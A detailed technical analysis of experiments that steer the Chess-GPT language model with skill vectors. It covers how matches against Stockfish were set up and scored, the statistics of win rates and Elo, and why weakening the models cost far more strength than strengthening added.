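The vector's direction matters as well as its size. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested several kinds of vector in nearly 500,000 edits, rescaling the vectors to make equally large changes. Random vectors left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. Vectors from a linear probe changed it in almost every case, and the edited model then put 88% of its probability on moves that were legal on the edited board.

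They also tried vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a few features from a large set, here 12,288. Edits based on these vectors scored 41%, but the unedited model also scores 41.0% on the edited board, so the vectors barely affected the moves.

In a test more relevant to contrastive skill vectors, Davis and colleagues added the model's complete state from six symbols later in the same game to its current state. Although this vector came from a real position, adding it reduced the probability of legal moves on the current board from 99.7% to 55%, and the probability of legal moves on the later board reached only 62%. They conclude that such a vector contains too much information. A contrastive vector contains less, but it still mixes skill with other differences between the strong and weak groups, so it probably contains more information than the probe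 vector and less than the complete state.

### Choosing the layer

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (preprint, January 2026) also compares the layers. Edits worked best in layers 3 to 7 and less well after that, although the probes identified pieces most accurately in layers 7 and 8. The preprint's explanation is that an early edit comes before the model has worked out the board state, and a late one comes after other computations have already used it.

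Karvonen's single-layer board edits follow a similar pattern. In the 8-layer model, the success rate rose from 7.7% in the first layer to 85.5% in the fifth, then fell to 42.5% in the last. The board probe was most accurate in the sixth layer, one layer after the best one to edit. Editing a single layer could thus work nearly as well as editing several, but it needed a larger scale and depended more heavily on the choice of layer.

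The most accurate skill probe is in the last layer, where adding a vector can hardly affect the model's judgement of a position, so choosing the layer by probe accuracy alone would be a mistake. Karvonen's settings for strengthening play include the last layer but start three or four layers earlier, so the change can still influence the choice of move. He doesn't report win rates for steering one layer at a time, so it is unclear which of the added vectors improve play.

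## Setting up and scoring the match against Stockfish

Karvonen judged each choice of layers and scale by the points the steered model scored against Stockfish. Those scores also depend on the match rules. Changing Stockfish's search limit, the scoring of unfinished games or the penalty for an illegal move can shift the win rate by several percentage points, about as much as steering raises it in games from the normal starting position.

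### How Stockfish plays at level 0

A chess engine examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, and scores the positions it reaches. The search depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead. Stockfish's Skill Level setting runs from 0 to 20, and only 20 gives full strength. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, at lower levels the engine keeps several candidate moves and sometimes plays a weaker one, with a probability that depends on the level.

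The engine makes this choice early in its search. *rshogi-core 0.1.4*, an engine for Japanese chess that copies Stockfish's strength settings, picks its move when the search depth reaches 1 plus the skill level. At level 0, it picks at depth 1, after looking at little beyond its own next move. It keeps searching until its time runs out, but then plays the move it already picked.

In Stockfish's source code, the choice is between the four best moves. Each move's score s gets a bonus, and the engine plays the move with the highest total. At level 0 the total is

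s + (120 × (best − s) + d × r) / 128

where best is the top move's score and r is a random whole number from 0 to 119. The value d is the gap between the best and fourth-best moves, up to a maximum of about one pawn. The first part of the bonus cancels 120/128 of a move's disadvantage, so a move that is three pawns worse than the best ends up less than a fifth of a pawn behind. The random part can add up to 0.93 of a pawn. If three moves are equally good and the fourth loses a knight, worth about three pawns, the engine plays the losing move about 10% of the time.

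Because the engine picks its move so early, extra thinking time hardly helps it. Karvonen had level 0 play White with 0.1 seconds per move against level 0 with 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, for 1,000 games each. White scored 51%, 45% and 45%. A hundredfold increase in time added about 40 rating points, all from the increase to 1 second. The drop from 51% to 45% is larger than chance would usually produce, and the early choice doesn't explain it. One possible cause is the table in which Stockfish stores positions it has already searched, since a long search on one move could improve the shallow scores on the next.

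Thinking time matters more at Stockfish's higher skill levels. In an online post, karvonenadam reported matches at 0.01 seconds per move in which level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0, and level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9. Both pairs are about 300 points apart in the official ratings, but these scores correspond to gaps of about 250 and 110 points. Level 15 should pick its move only at depth 16, and a hundredth of a second may be too short to reach that depth.

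### What a rating of 1300 means

A second Stockfish setting, UCI_Elo, accepts a target rating between 1320 and 3190 and converts it to a skill level. Under the formula in *rshogi-core 0.1.4*, 1320 gives level 0 and 2000 gives about level 4.2. A reply in the online discussion *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?* explains that the minimum at the time, 1350, was simply the rating Stockfish achieved at level 0.

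Stockfish's developers tie that rating scale to the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines by their results against each other. When Joost VandeVondele added the setting in 2019, he used a single engine with a CCRL rating of about 2000 as the reference point. In his note, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), he says the ratings are mostly a matter of internal consistency and calls the link to CCRL "a bit weak".

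Since only rating differences are meaningful, every rating list needs a reference player. According to Stockfish's FAQ, ratings from lists with different reference players or different pools of opponents can't be compared. Level 0's rating of 1300 therefore doesn't imply that it would score 50% against a person rated 1300, and it may well be stronger than that person. One poster in the forum thread *UCI_Elo* claims that a CCRL rating of 1700 corresponds to over 2000 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. In a note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* (2015), the Stockfish developer Marco Costalba wrote that even level 0 was too strong for many beginners.

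Karvonen rounded the official 1320 down to 1300 because he believed his engine had less time per move than in the official tests. He describes those tests as using 120 seconds per move, but Stockfish gives the time control as 120s+1s, which means 120 seconds for the whole game plus one second for each move. In a 60-move game that averages 3 seconds per move, less than the 10 seconds he allowed. On the engines' own scale, 1300 still seems a fair estimate.

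### The match protocol

For the steering matches, Karvonen played the models against Stockfish 16 at level 0, with 5,000 games for each combination of model, starting position and vector. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* mentions 30,000 games across six configurations. The two models have twelve configurations between them, so 30,000 is presumably the total for each model. If it were the total for both, each result would be based on only 2,500 games.

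The engine could search at most 100,000 nodes, or positions, per move. Unlike a time limit, a node limit allows the same amount of search on a fast computer as on a slow or busy one. Level 0 needs far fewer nodes than this to pick its move. In an example from Stockfish, a search to depth 1 from the starting position takes 20 nodes.

Play stops at turn 90, shortly before the game record would exceed the model's context window. Stockfish then evaluates the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A side ahead by more than 100 centipawns is given the win, and otherwise the game is a draw. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a lead of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays itself at full strength. Most of the remaining games would be draws, so such a lead is worth about three-quarters of a point on average, but the rule awards a full point. Weak players would convert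 the lead even less predictably.

An error in the first blog post illustrates how much the scoring of unfinished games can matter. Karvonen had counted them all as draws, then evaluated the final positions and found that 77% were wins for Stockfish. This correction lowered the model's score in those games from 50% to at most 23%. If one game in ten were unfinished (a hypothetical figure), the overall win rate would fall by at least 2.7 points. The paper doesn't give the share of games that reached turn 90 in the steering matches, and a vector could change that share, for example by making the model lose sooner.

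Even without steering, the two models have different win rates in different parts of the paper:

| Model | General benchmark | Steering matches | Change in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 64% | 69.6% | +44 |
| 8 layers | 46% | 49.6% | +25 |

The general benchmark used 1,000 games per opponent, so chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the larger model's 5.6 percentage points. The switch from a time limit to a node limit may have contributed, but it is unlikely to account for all 44 rating points, because a hundredfold change in thinking time is worth about 40. Karvonen doesn't explain the difference. It is safest to compare a steered model with the unsteered result from the same set of matches. Comparing the larger model's steered 72.3% with 64% instead of 69.6% would triple its apparent gain.

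### Colour, temperature and illegal moves

The paper doesn't state which colour the model plays, how it samples its moves or what happens after an illegal one. For the steering matches, the instructions in *chess_llm_interpretability* refer users to a separate program, chess_gpt_eval. A published version of that program, modified to test other kinds of chess model, suggests likely answers, but its settings may differ from those used for the reported results.

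The adapted program keeps detailed statistics on illegal attempts only for White, which suggests that the language model always plays White. Playing White would raise its score slightly. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) collected 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. White won 49.1% of them and drew 6.2%, for a score of 52.2%, or an advantage of about 15 rating points. The advantage is the same with and without steering, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But matches played only as White can't show whether the vector also works for Black, and Karvonen measured the vector only on White's turns.

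On its first attempt at each move, the model samples at a temperature of 0.001, so it nearly always chooses its most probable move and gives the same reply to the same game record. The variety between games therefore comes from Stockfish's random choices. The adapted program discards any game identical to an earlier one. Short games are the most likely to repeat, so this rule would tend to remove quick wins and quick losses.

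If the move is illegal, the model tries again at a higher temperature, and after five illegal attempts it loses the game. It also loses if it writes a result such as "1-0" instead of a move, because the program treats this as a resignation. Strong players tend to resign hopeless positions, so a skill vector could conceivably lead the model to resign games it might have saved.

The number of attempts has a large effect on the score. If each attempted move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of playing n moves without an illegal attempt is pⁿ. For 40 moves this gives:

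| Legal move rate | Chance of no illegal attempt |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99.8% | 92% |
| 99.6% | 85% |
| 98% | 45% |

If the first illegal attempt ended the game, a model with a 98% legal move rate, the minimum Karvonen accepted, would lose more than half its games through illegal attempts. Suppose that, under this rule, a vector raised the larger model's legal move rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and did nothing else. The share of games without an illegal attempt would rise from 92.3% to 96.1%, and the win rate would rise in proportion from 69.6% to 72.4%, which is almost exactly the win rate the steered model achieved.

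Allowing five attempts per move makes it much less plausible that the gain comes from fewer illegal moves. If each retry succeeds half the time (an invented figure), a model with a 98% legal move rate fails all five attempts on 0.02 × 0.5⁴ of its moves, or 0.125%, and so loses about 5% of its 40-move games on illegal moves. At a 99.8% legal move rate, it loses only 0.5% of games this way, so a vector that reduced illegal moves could add little. Retries may succeed less often than this, because a model that has lost track of the position can repeat the same kind of mistake.

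*chessLLM*, which describes another chess model that writes moves character by character, shows how much illegal moves can lower a match score. The model made 99.22% legal moves when playing itself, but it forfeited 24 of 60 games against Stockfish on illegal moves. The formula predicts about 16 forfeits for 40-move games. The model may reach positions it handles poorly more often against an engine than against itself. It scored 17.5% overall but 29% in the games it didn't forfeit, a difference of about 115 rating points.

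### How many games are enough

A model of constant strength will still score differently from one match to the next. Let w be the share of games it wins and d the share it draws, so that its win rate is s = w + d/2. The variance of the score in a single game is the average squared score minus the square of the average score:

variance = w × 1² + d × (1/2)² − s² = s(1 − s) − d/4

The last step uses w = s − d/2. Draws reduce the variance because they lie between the two extremes. The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in the win rate over n independent games, is

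SE = √((s(1 − s) − d/4) / n)

For 5,000 games at a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.71 percentage points without draws and 0.63 if a fifth of the games are drawn. About 95% of the time, the measured win rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or 1.4 points without draws. At the 81.2% that level 2 scored against level 0, this margin is 1.1 points, close to the figure of about 1 point that karvonenadam gave.

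A steering experiment compares two win rates, and each has its own error. For independent matches, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When two win rates are both near 50% and each is measured over 5,000 games, the standard error of the difference between them is 1 percentage point. A measured difference of less than 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

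An experimenter planning a match needs more games than this suggests, because a true difference of 1.96 standard errors would fall short of the 95% threshold about half the time. To detect a difference 80% of the time, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and ignoring draws gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × s(1 − s) / δ²

The table gives how many games each of the two models needs to play, assuming both have about the same variance. The last column is close to the unsteered models' win rates on randomised boards.

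| Difference to detect | Win rate near 50% | Near 70% | Near 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 33,000 | 21,100 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 3,700 | 2,300 |
| 10 points | 390 | 330 | 210 |

Detecting a difference a third as large takes nine times as many games. With 5,000 games per side, a match can reliably detect differences in win rate of at least 2.8 percentage points when the win rate is 50%, and 2.6 when it is 70%. This is far more precise than necessary to detect the drop in win rate from a weakening vector, but only just precise enough to detect the larger model's gain from a strengthening vector.

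These calculations assume that the experimenter chose the settings before playing the games. If Karvonen had tried 20 settings that made no difference, with 5,000 games each, the best of them would on average have scored about 1.2 percentage points above the model's true win rate of 70%. Playing new games with the best-scoring setting removes this bias. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported games were separate from those used to choose the settings.

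### Paired openings and reversed colours

Part of the chance variation comes from the starting position, since some openings suit White or lead to positions the model handles badly. If the steered and unsteered models play from the same set of openings, this part largely cancels when one subtracts their scores. Let v be the variance of a single game's score and ρ the correlation between the two models' results from the same opening. The standard error of the difference is then

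√(2v(1 − ρ) / n)

If ρ is 0.3, the experimenter needs 30% fewer games for the same precision. Pairing should help most when some starting positions are much better than others, as when games begin with random moves. If every game starts from the normal position, the experimenter must prescribe the opening moves to create pairs.

Reversing the colours is another way to pair games. Two players play the same opening twice, each taking White once, so neither benefits if the opening favours one side. In NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a new version of Stockfish played 500 games against an older one, winning 223, drawing 234 and losing 43, a rating advantage of 131 points. The 95% margin of error would be 22 points if the games were independent, but is 12.8 when they are treated as 250 pairs. Reaching that margin with independent games would take about three times as many.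 The pair totals varied little, with the new version scoring 1.5 points out of 2 in 179 of the 250 pairs. Pairs involving a model like Chess-GPT would probably vary more, because both sides blunder often.

### Direct matches between models

The steered model could also play the unsteered one directly. Suppose there is time for N games, the models are nearly equal, and draws are rare. If each model plays N/2 games against Stockfish and wins about half of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1/N). If the models play all N games against each other, the standard error of the score is √(1/(4N)), which is half as large. A small rating difference shifts the measured quantity by about the same amount in both designs, so the direct match needs a quarter as many games for the same precision.

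Badanin uses both kinds of match to evaluate CHSM8, a chess transformer with 210 million parameters that follows written instructions about playing style. He estimates its rating from games against Stockfish 17.1 set to a UCI_Elo of 2000, with alternating colours. The base model's rating of 1837 on this scale corresponds to a score of about 28%. A chess library restricts the model to legal moves, so it is never penalised for illegal ones.

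In 200-game matches, the base model beat every other public model Badanin tested that was trained without preference tuning, rewards or search, including one with 13 times as many parameters. Badanin puts the margin of error at about 50 rating points for 200 games and 30 for 1,000. If there are no draws, a model has to score above 57% over 200 games to fall outside the 95% range for equal players. A match of that length can show which of two clearly unequal models is stronger, but would probably not detect an improvement of 20 or 30 rating points.

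Two models that always choose their most probable move will repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position. In the self-play tests of style, Badanin therefore starts from a range of standard openings and plays each one twice, swapping colours for the second game. A computer with four graphics processors plays 12,000 of these games in ten minutes, about five times as fast as against Stockfish. However, a steered Chess-GPT and its unsteered copy would share most of their weaknesses, and might fail to punish mistakes that other opponents would exploit, so a direct match can't fully replace games against an outside opponent.

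### Playing more than one opponent

A player's score against one opponent can differ from what their ratings predict, because it also depends on how the two players' strengths and styles match. Stockfish at level 0 makes an unusual kind of mistake because it chooses moves semi-randomly from a short list after a very shallow search. A vector that helped the model exploit those mistakes would raise its score against Stockfish without necessarily helping it against human players with the same rating as Stockfish at that level.

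Karvonen saw a possible case of this when he trained another model on games played by Stockfish instead of people. He reported that this model was 100 to 200 points stronger against Stockfish, but cautioned that such training data probably helps with this particular benchmark. Some of the training games were between Stockfish and a player making random moves, which may have made the model better at handling strange positions.

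Playing against several Stockfish levels would show whether a gain is consistent. Suppose a vector adds 50 points to a model rated 1400, raising its score against level 0 from 64% to 70%. Level 2 is about 250 points stronger than level 0, so the score against it should rise from 29% to 35%. A gain that appeared only at level 0 would suggest that the vector helped the model exploit mistakes specific to that level. Karvonen tested the unsteered models against a range of levels but reports results for the steered models only against level 0.

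Stronger and weaker opponents also help when a score approaches 0% or 100%. At a score of 5%, a change of one percentage point shifts the estimated rating by about 37 points, compared with 7 at 50%, so a small chance error in the score becomes a large error in the rating. The weakened models score in this low range against level 0, and games against an easier opponent would give a more precise estimate of their strength.

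Different levels of one engine still share the same basic style. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* describes a benchmark that uses several levels of another engine, Komodo Dragon, which has ratings on chess.com. This places language models on the same scale as the site's human players, although the estimates still depend on games against a single engine. It would be natural to test Chess-GPT against one of the Maia networks as well, since they imitate human players of a given rating and so make more humanlike mistakes.

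## Results from the normal starting position

In games from the normal starting position, adding the skill vector made both models slightly stronger, and subtracting it made them far weaker. Karvonen reports the following win rates against Stockfish level 0, each over 5,000 games. The Elo formula turns them into rating differences:

| Model | Steering | Win rate | Rating relative to level 0 | Change from steering |
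|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 69.6% | +144 | |
| 16 layers | Strengthen | 72.3% | +167 | +23 (±15) |
| 16 layers | Weaken | 11.9% | −348 | −492 (±18) |
| 8 layers | None | 49.6% | −3 | |
| 8 layers | Strengthen | 54.8% | +33 | +36 (±14) |
| 8 layers | Weaken | 5.5% | −494 | −491 (±23) |

The figures in brackets are 95% margins for sampling error, ignoring draws.

If these ratings held in direct matches, the strengthened models would score 53% and 55% against their unsteered copies. The unsteered models would score about 94% against their weakened copies. The smaller model's measured gain was 13 rating points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

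### Sampling error and the choice of settings

The 16-layer model gained 2.7 percentage points, which is 3.0 times the standard error, and the 8-layer model gained 5.2 points, which is 5.2 times the standard error. If the vector had no effect, chance would produce a gain as large as the 16-layer model's about 0.15% of the time. Draws strengthen the evidence a little because they reduce the standard error. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 16-layer model against level 0 under somewhat different rules, and the model drew 24% of its games. With that share of draws, the 16-layer model's gain would be 3.5 times the standard error.

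However, Karvonen reports the best settings he found. If 20 settings had no effect, the best of them would still beat the unsteered 16-layer model by 2.7 points or more about 2% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a single setting. The gain is therefore probably real, but may well be smaller than reported. Choosing the best setting in this way would almost never produce the 8-layer model's gain of 5.2 points. The losses are more than 50 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance or selection.

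### Limited room for improvement

The models could lose nearly 500 points but gain only about 30, partly because Karvonen steered them about two and a half to three times as hard when weakening them as when strengthening them. He tried other strengthening settings, but none worked better, so the rest of the asymmetry still needs explaining.

Karvonen suggests that the models had little room to improve. The games in their training data have an average rating of 1,690, which he considers higher than the models' own ability. One can put the idea as a rule:

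playing strength ≈ the lower of the imitated strength and the model's own ability

A model that imitates 1690-rated players but has the ability of a 1550 player would play at 1550. Steering it to imitate 2050-rated players wouldn't improve its play, because it couldn't find the moves they would find, but steering it to imitate 1100-rated players would lower its play to 1100.

This comparison needs both ratings on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues measured Stockfish on Lichess's scale by playing it against Maia bots there. They rated levels 1, 3 and 5 at 1552, 1842 and 2142, a rise of nearly 150 points per level, which would put level 0 at about 1405. The unsteered 16-layer model would then be rated about 1550 and the 8-layer model about 1400. Both are still below 1690, so Karvonen's premise holds, although the larger model falls short by only about 140 points.

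Two of Zhang and colleagues' models outplayed everyone they had learned from by choosing the most probable move, so the training average isn't a limit in itself. If Chess-GPT plays below its training average despite choosing moves the same way, something else must be limiting it, such as errors in tracking the board or failure to see tactics. Karvonen's explanation therefore depends on a limit to the models' ability.

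A strict version of the rule would allow no gain, but small gains could still arise if the model sometimes estimates the players' strength as lower than its own ability, perhaps after it has made a bad move. Steering would then help mainly in those games.

Frisoni and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the model could improve. They fine-tuned copies of the 16-layer model on the games of ten grandmasters, one copy per player. Their rules were stricter than Karvonen's because a single illegal move lost the game. Under these rules, the original model scored 54.1% and the fine-tuned copies scored 57.8% to 65.6%, an improvement of 26 to 84 rating points. When a program restricted the five best copies to legal moves, their average score rose to 77.1%. That is 67 rating points above the unsteered model's result in Karvonen's matches, where it could retry after an illegal move.

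A network of this size can therefore play better than Chess-GPT did with the vector. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have given the copies abilities that the original lacked. Steering is limited by what the original weights can do, and these results don't measure that.

### Damage unrelated to skill

Subtracting the vector could also weaken a model by disturbing computations unrelated to estimating strength. Most positions have more bad moves than good ones, so a disturbance is far more likely to lower the score than to raise it.

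Steering can do this kind of damage in general-purpose language models, but it doesn't always. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering four models along random directions lowered their average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on two standard knowledge tests by less than 5%.

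*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) suggests how a contrastive vector could contain both a useful part and a harmful one. In experiments on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length lay along "sharp" directions, in which the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive to small changes in the vector. In one test, the part along these directions disrupted the intended control whether the vector was added or subtracted.

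If the skill vector has such a part, the damage would reduce the gain and increase the loss. Suppose that the shift in imitated skill is worth s rating points in either direction, and the damage always costs d points. For the 16-layer model,

s − d = 23 and s + d = 492

which gives s ≈ 258 and d ≈ 235. These values aren't real estimates, because Karvonen used different layers and a larger total push for weakening. They do show that a vector could have a substantial effect on imitated skill in both directions and still produce a lopsided result, with no ceiling involved.

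The size of the loss is hard to explain by imitation of weak players alone. At a temperature near zero, Zhang and colleagues' model trained on players below 1000 was rated about 1450 on the Lichess scale. Stockfish level 0 is rated about 1405, so that model should score around 56% against it. The weakened Chess-GPT models scored 11.9% and 5.5%, which corresponds to ratings of about 1060 and 910. Karvonen's matches probably also used a temperature near zero, which should have filtered out individual blunders in the same way if the models were faithfully imitating weak players.

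The vector may have pushed the model well below the level of the weak players in its data, towards imitating someone who plays almost at random. Chess-GPT's training data also included few games by players below 1000, so it may imitate them poorly. Still, a drop this large suggests that the weakened models were not playing like the players below 1550 whose games defined the weak end of the vector.

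### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to have the weakened model predict the moves of real weak players. If it has shifted towards imitating them, it should predict their moves better than the unsteered model does, and strong players' moves worse. The gap between the weakest and strongest Maia versions suggests an effect of up to about five percentage points. If steering has instead damaged the model generally, its accuracy should fall for both groups.

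Weak players' game records contain only legal moves, so imitating those players better should not make a model write more illegal moves. If the legal move rate fell from 99.8% towards the 98% that Karvonen allowed, some of the lost strength would probably be due to damage to the model.

The pattern of mistakes could also help. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied human errors in endings with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. They defined a position's blunder potential β as the share of legal moves that throw away a win or a draw. Human error rates roughly followed

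error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c is how strongly a player favours a sound move over a blunder. It was about 15 for online amateurs and 100 for top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players, while someone moving at random would err 50% of the time. A model imitating weaker humans should follow a similar curve with a lower c. A damaged model might instead blunder in positions that almost any human would handle correctly.

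Another informative test, which Karvonen doesn't report, would be to add the vector at the same layers and scale used to subtract it (layers 1–15 at +0.1 for the 16-layer model). If a ceiling on ability is the only obstacle, the win rate should stay close to its unsteered value. A sharp fall would show that a change this large harms play even in the direction of greater skill.

These comparisons are cleaner when both versions of the model choose moves in the same positions. Jiao and colleagues did this with Maia-2, a network that takes the players' ratings as input. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blundered at the lowest rating setting and switched to the best move at some higher one, without switching back. Collecting similar positions for Chess-GPT, with different scales of the vector in place of ratings, would show whether its moves change as gradually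 as Maia-2's do with explicit ratings.

### Feedback through the game record

In a full game, a move changed by steering also affects later play. It leads to a different position and a different reply from Stockfish, and both moves become part of the text that the model reads next. The model estimates the players' strength from that text, so these moves may change its estimate in addition to the vector's direct effect.

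As an invented example, suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to White being a strong or a weak player. White then makes ten moves, each of which a strong player would choose 50% of the time and a weak player 40%. Each move multiplies the odds of a strong player by 1.25, so after ten moves the probability is about 90%. If one of those moves is instead a blunder that weak players make 60% of the time and strong players 10%, that move divides the odds by six, and the probability after ten moves is only about 55%. Steering that causes or prevents one such blunder can therefore change how the model plays for the rest of the game.

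Research confirms that earlier moves help predict human moves. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) improved a network's accuracy by 5.24 percentage points by adding the last 20 moves to its input, which already included both players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues' network also improved substantially when they gave it the seven previous positions, but giving it 31 produced no significant further gain. These gains may not come from estimating skill, because recent moves also reveal a player's plans.

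*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of feedback directly in a different task. Language models kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, but Chess-GPT writes its moves without such reasoning.

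Feedback could contribute to the asymmetry. Bad moves make the game record look weaker, which makes further bad moves more likely. Good moves can raise the model's estimate of the player's skill, but this doesn't help a model that already plays as well as it can. Feedback also makes damage harder to distinguish from imitation. If the vector first causes a blunder by disrupting the model's tracking of the board, the weak-looking record may then lead the model to imitate a weak player.

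An experimenter could isolate the effect of the record by giving the unsteered model two records that lead to the same position, one with sensible moves and one in which both sides made blunders that cancelled out. Since the board is identical, any difference in the model's next move would come from the record. The experimenter could also steer the model for only the first 20 moves, then compare its later play with that of an unsteered model in the same positions.

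### How small changes add up

Even without feedback, a small change per move can have a large effect over a game. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) gives an average length of 40 moves per side for 4.78 million games. Zhang and colleagues' games between a chess model and Stockfish were similar, at 38.2 moves. If a model blunders with probability b on each move, its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is (1 − b)⁴⁰:

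| Chance of a blunder per move | Games without a blunder |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 55% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 3% | 30% |

Cutting the chance of a blunder on each move from 2% to 1.5% prevents only one blunder every 200 moves, but it raises the share of blunder-free games by 10 percentage points.

If the model wins every game in which it doesn't blunder and loses the rest, the 16-layer model's win rates imply that strengthening reduced its chance of blundering from 0.90% to 0.81% per move, or about one fewer blunder every 27 games. Weakening increased the chance to 5.2% per move.

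This calculation assumes that every move carries the same risk, which isn't true of human play. Anderson and colleagues found that players rated 2700 erred more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3. Improvements may be just as uneven. When Zhang and colleagues lowered a model's temperature, its moves improved its chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but much of this came from large improvements in a few positions. A skill vector could also leave most moves unchanged and help only in a few critical positions.

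The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. Besides the possible feedback through the record, a mistake can leave a player in a difficult position where further mistakes are more likely. Blunders would then cluster in some games, and more games would have none than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

The assumption that one blunder decides the game is probably the least realistic, because Stockfish at level 0 often blunders too. The assumption also depends on what counts as a blunder. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) defines a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning, calculated with Lichess's formula, by at least 30 percentage points, while Jiao and colleagues set the threshold at 10. Losing a knight in an equal position lowers the chance by about 25 points, so it is a blunder only by the second definition. A player who loses a knight when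 nine pawns ahead gives up only about 6 points and would usually still win.

### Why the win rate can't reveal the change per move

A different assumption about blunders leads to very different rates. Suppose both sides blunder, each blunder hands the advantage to the opponent, and whoever blunders last loses. The model's chance of winning is then roughly the engine's share of all blunders. If the engine blunders on 3% of its moves (an invented figure), the 16-layer model's results imply the following:

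| Steering | Win rate | Blunders per move if the first one loses | Blunders per move if the last one loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 0.90% | 1.3% |
| Strengthen | 72.3% | 0.81% | 1.1% |
| Weaken | 11.9% | 5.2% | 22% |

The same drop in win rate could mean that the weakened model blunders either about 6 times or about 17 times as often as before.

Karvonen's steering results give only win rates, which also don't show when in the game the moves changed. A model that blunders on 2% of its moves throughout gets through 40 moves without a blunder 45% of the time, and so does one that blunders on 1% of its first 20 moves and 3% of its last 20. Measuring how much each move improved, and at what stage, would require scoring the individual moves with a strong engine, as Kolasani and colleagues did for general-purpose language models.

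## Results from randomised positions

Karvonen repeated the matches from randomised boards, where the first 20 moves are random. Both models lost most of their strength, and adding the skill vector restored about half of it. The win rates against Stockfish level 0, again over 5,000 games each, were:

| Model | Steering | Win rate | Rating relative to level 0 | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
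| 16 layers | None | 16.7% | −279 | |
| 16 layers | Strengthen | 43.2% | −48 | +232 (±16) |
| 16 layers | Weaken | 5.9% | −481 | −202 (±24) |
| 8 layers | None | 15.7% | −292 | |
| 8 layers | Strengthen | 31.3% | −137 | +155 (±17) |
| 8 layers | Weaken | 3.6% | −571 | −279 (±29) |

The brackets again give 95% margins for sampling error. The gains from strengthening are 30 and 19 times their standard errors, so neither chance nor picking the best settings could have produced them.

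The 20 random moves are probably ten by each side. Karvonen elsewhere equates the tenth turn of a game with 20 total moves, and a notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* separates match logs with 10 random moves from those with none.

### What "2.6 times" means

Karvonen describes the larger model's gain as an improvement in win rate of up to 2.6 times (43.2 divided by 16.7). That ratio is so high partly because the starting win rate was so low. In the Elo formula, a gain of 232 points multiplies the odds of scoring, E / (1 − E), by 3.8, wherever the player starts. The effect on the win rate itself varies a lot:

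| Win rate before | Win rate after +232 points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 3.3 |
| 16.7% | 43.2% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 79% | 1.6 |
| 69.6% | 90% | 1.3 |

The gain is still large in rating points. It is ten times the 23 points the same model gained from the normal starting position. The smaller model gained 155 points, about four times its 36-point gain from that position.

*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that steering recovered about half of the models' lost performance. This holds whether performance is measured in percentage points or rating points. The random moves lowered the 16-layer model's performance by 52.9 percentage points, and steering restored 26.5 of them, or 50%. Its rating fell by 423 points, of which steering restored 232, or 55%. The 8-layer model regained 46% of its lost percentage points and 54% of its lost rating points.

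One can also compare each version of a model with itself, from the normal position and from randomised boards. The random moves then cost the following number of rating points:

| Steering | 16 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 423 | 289 |
| Strengthen | 214 | 170 |
| Weaken | 133 | 77 |

Random openings hurt the unsteered models most. The losses in the last row may be small only because the weakened models were already playing poorly.

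### Reading random moves as weak play

The collapse first raised the question of whether the models had learned only superficial patterns. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* proposes instead that the models were imitating weak players. People who open a game with random-looking moves are probably not good players, so a model that predicts game records well should continue with legal but weak moves.

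To illustrate how strong this inference could be, suppose a weak player would choose a typical random move 2% of the time and a strong player 1%. Each such move would double the odds that White is weak, and ten would multiply them by 1,024. Hardly anyone in the training data plays at random, but weak players come closer to it than strong ones, and nothing in the game record indicates that a program made the moves.

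Karvonen applied the 16-layer model's skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings. The probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

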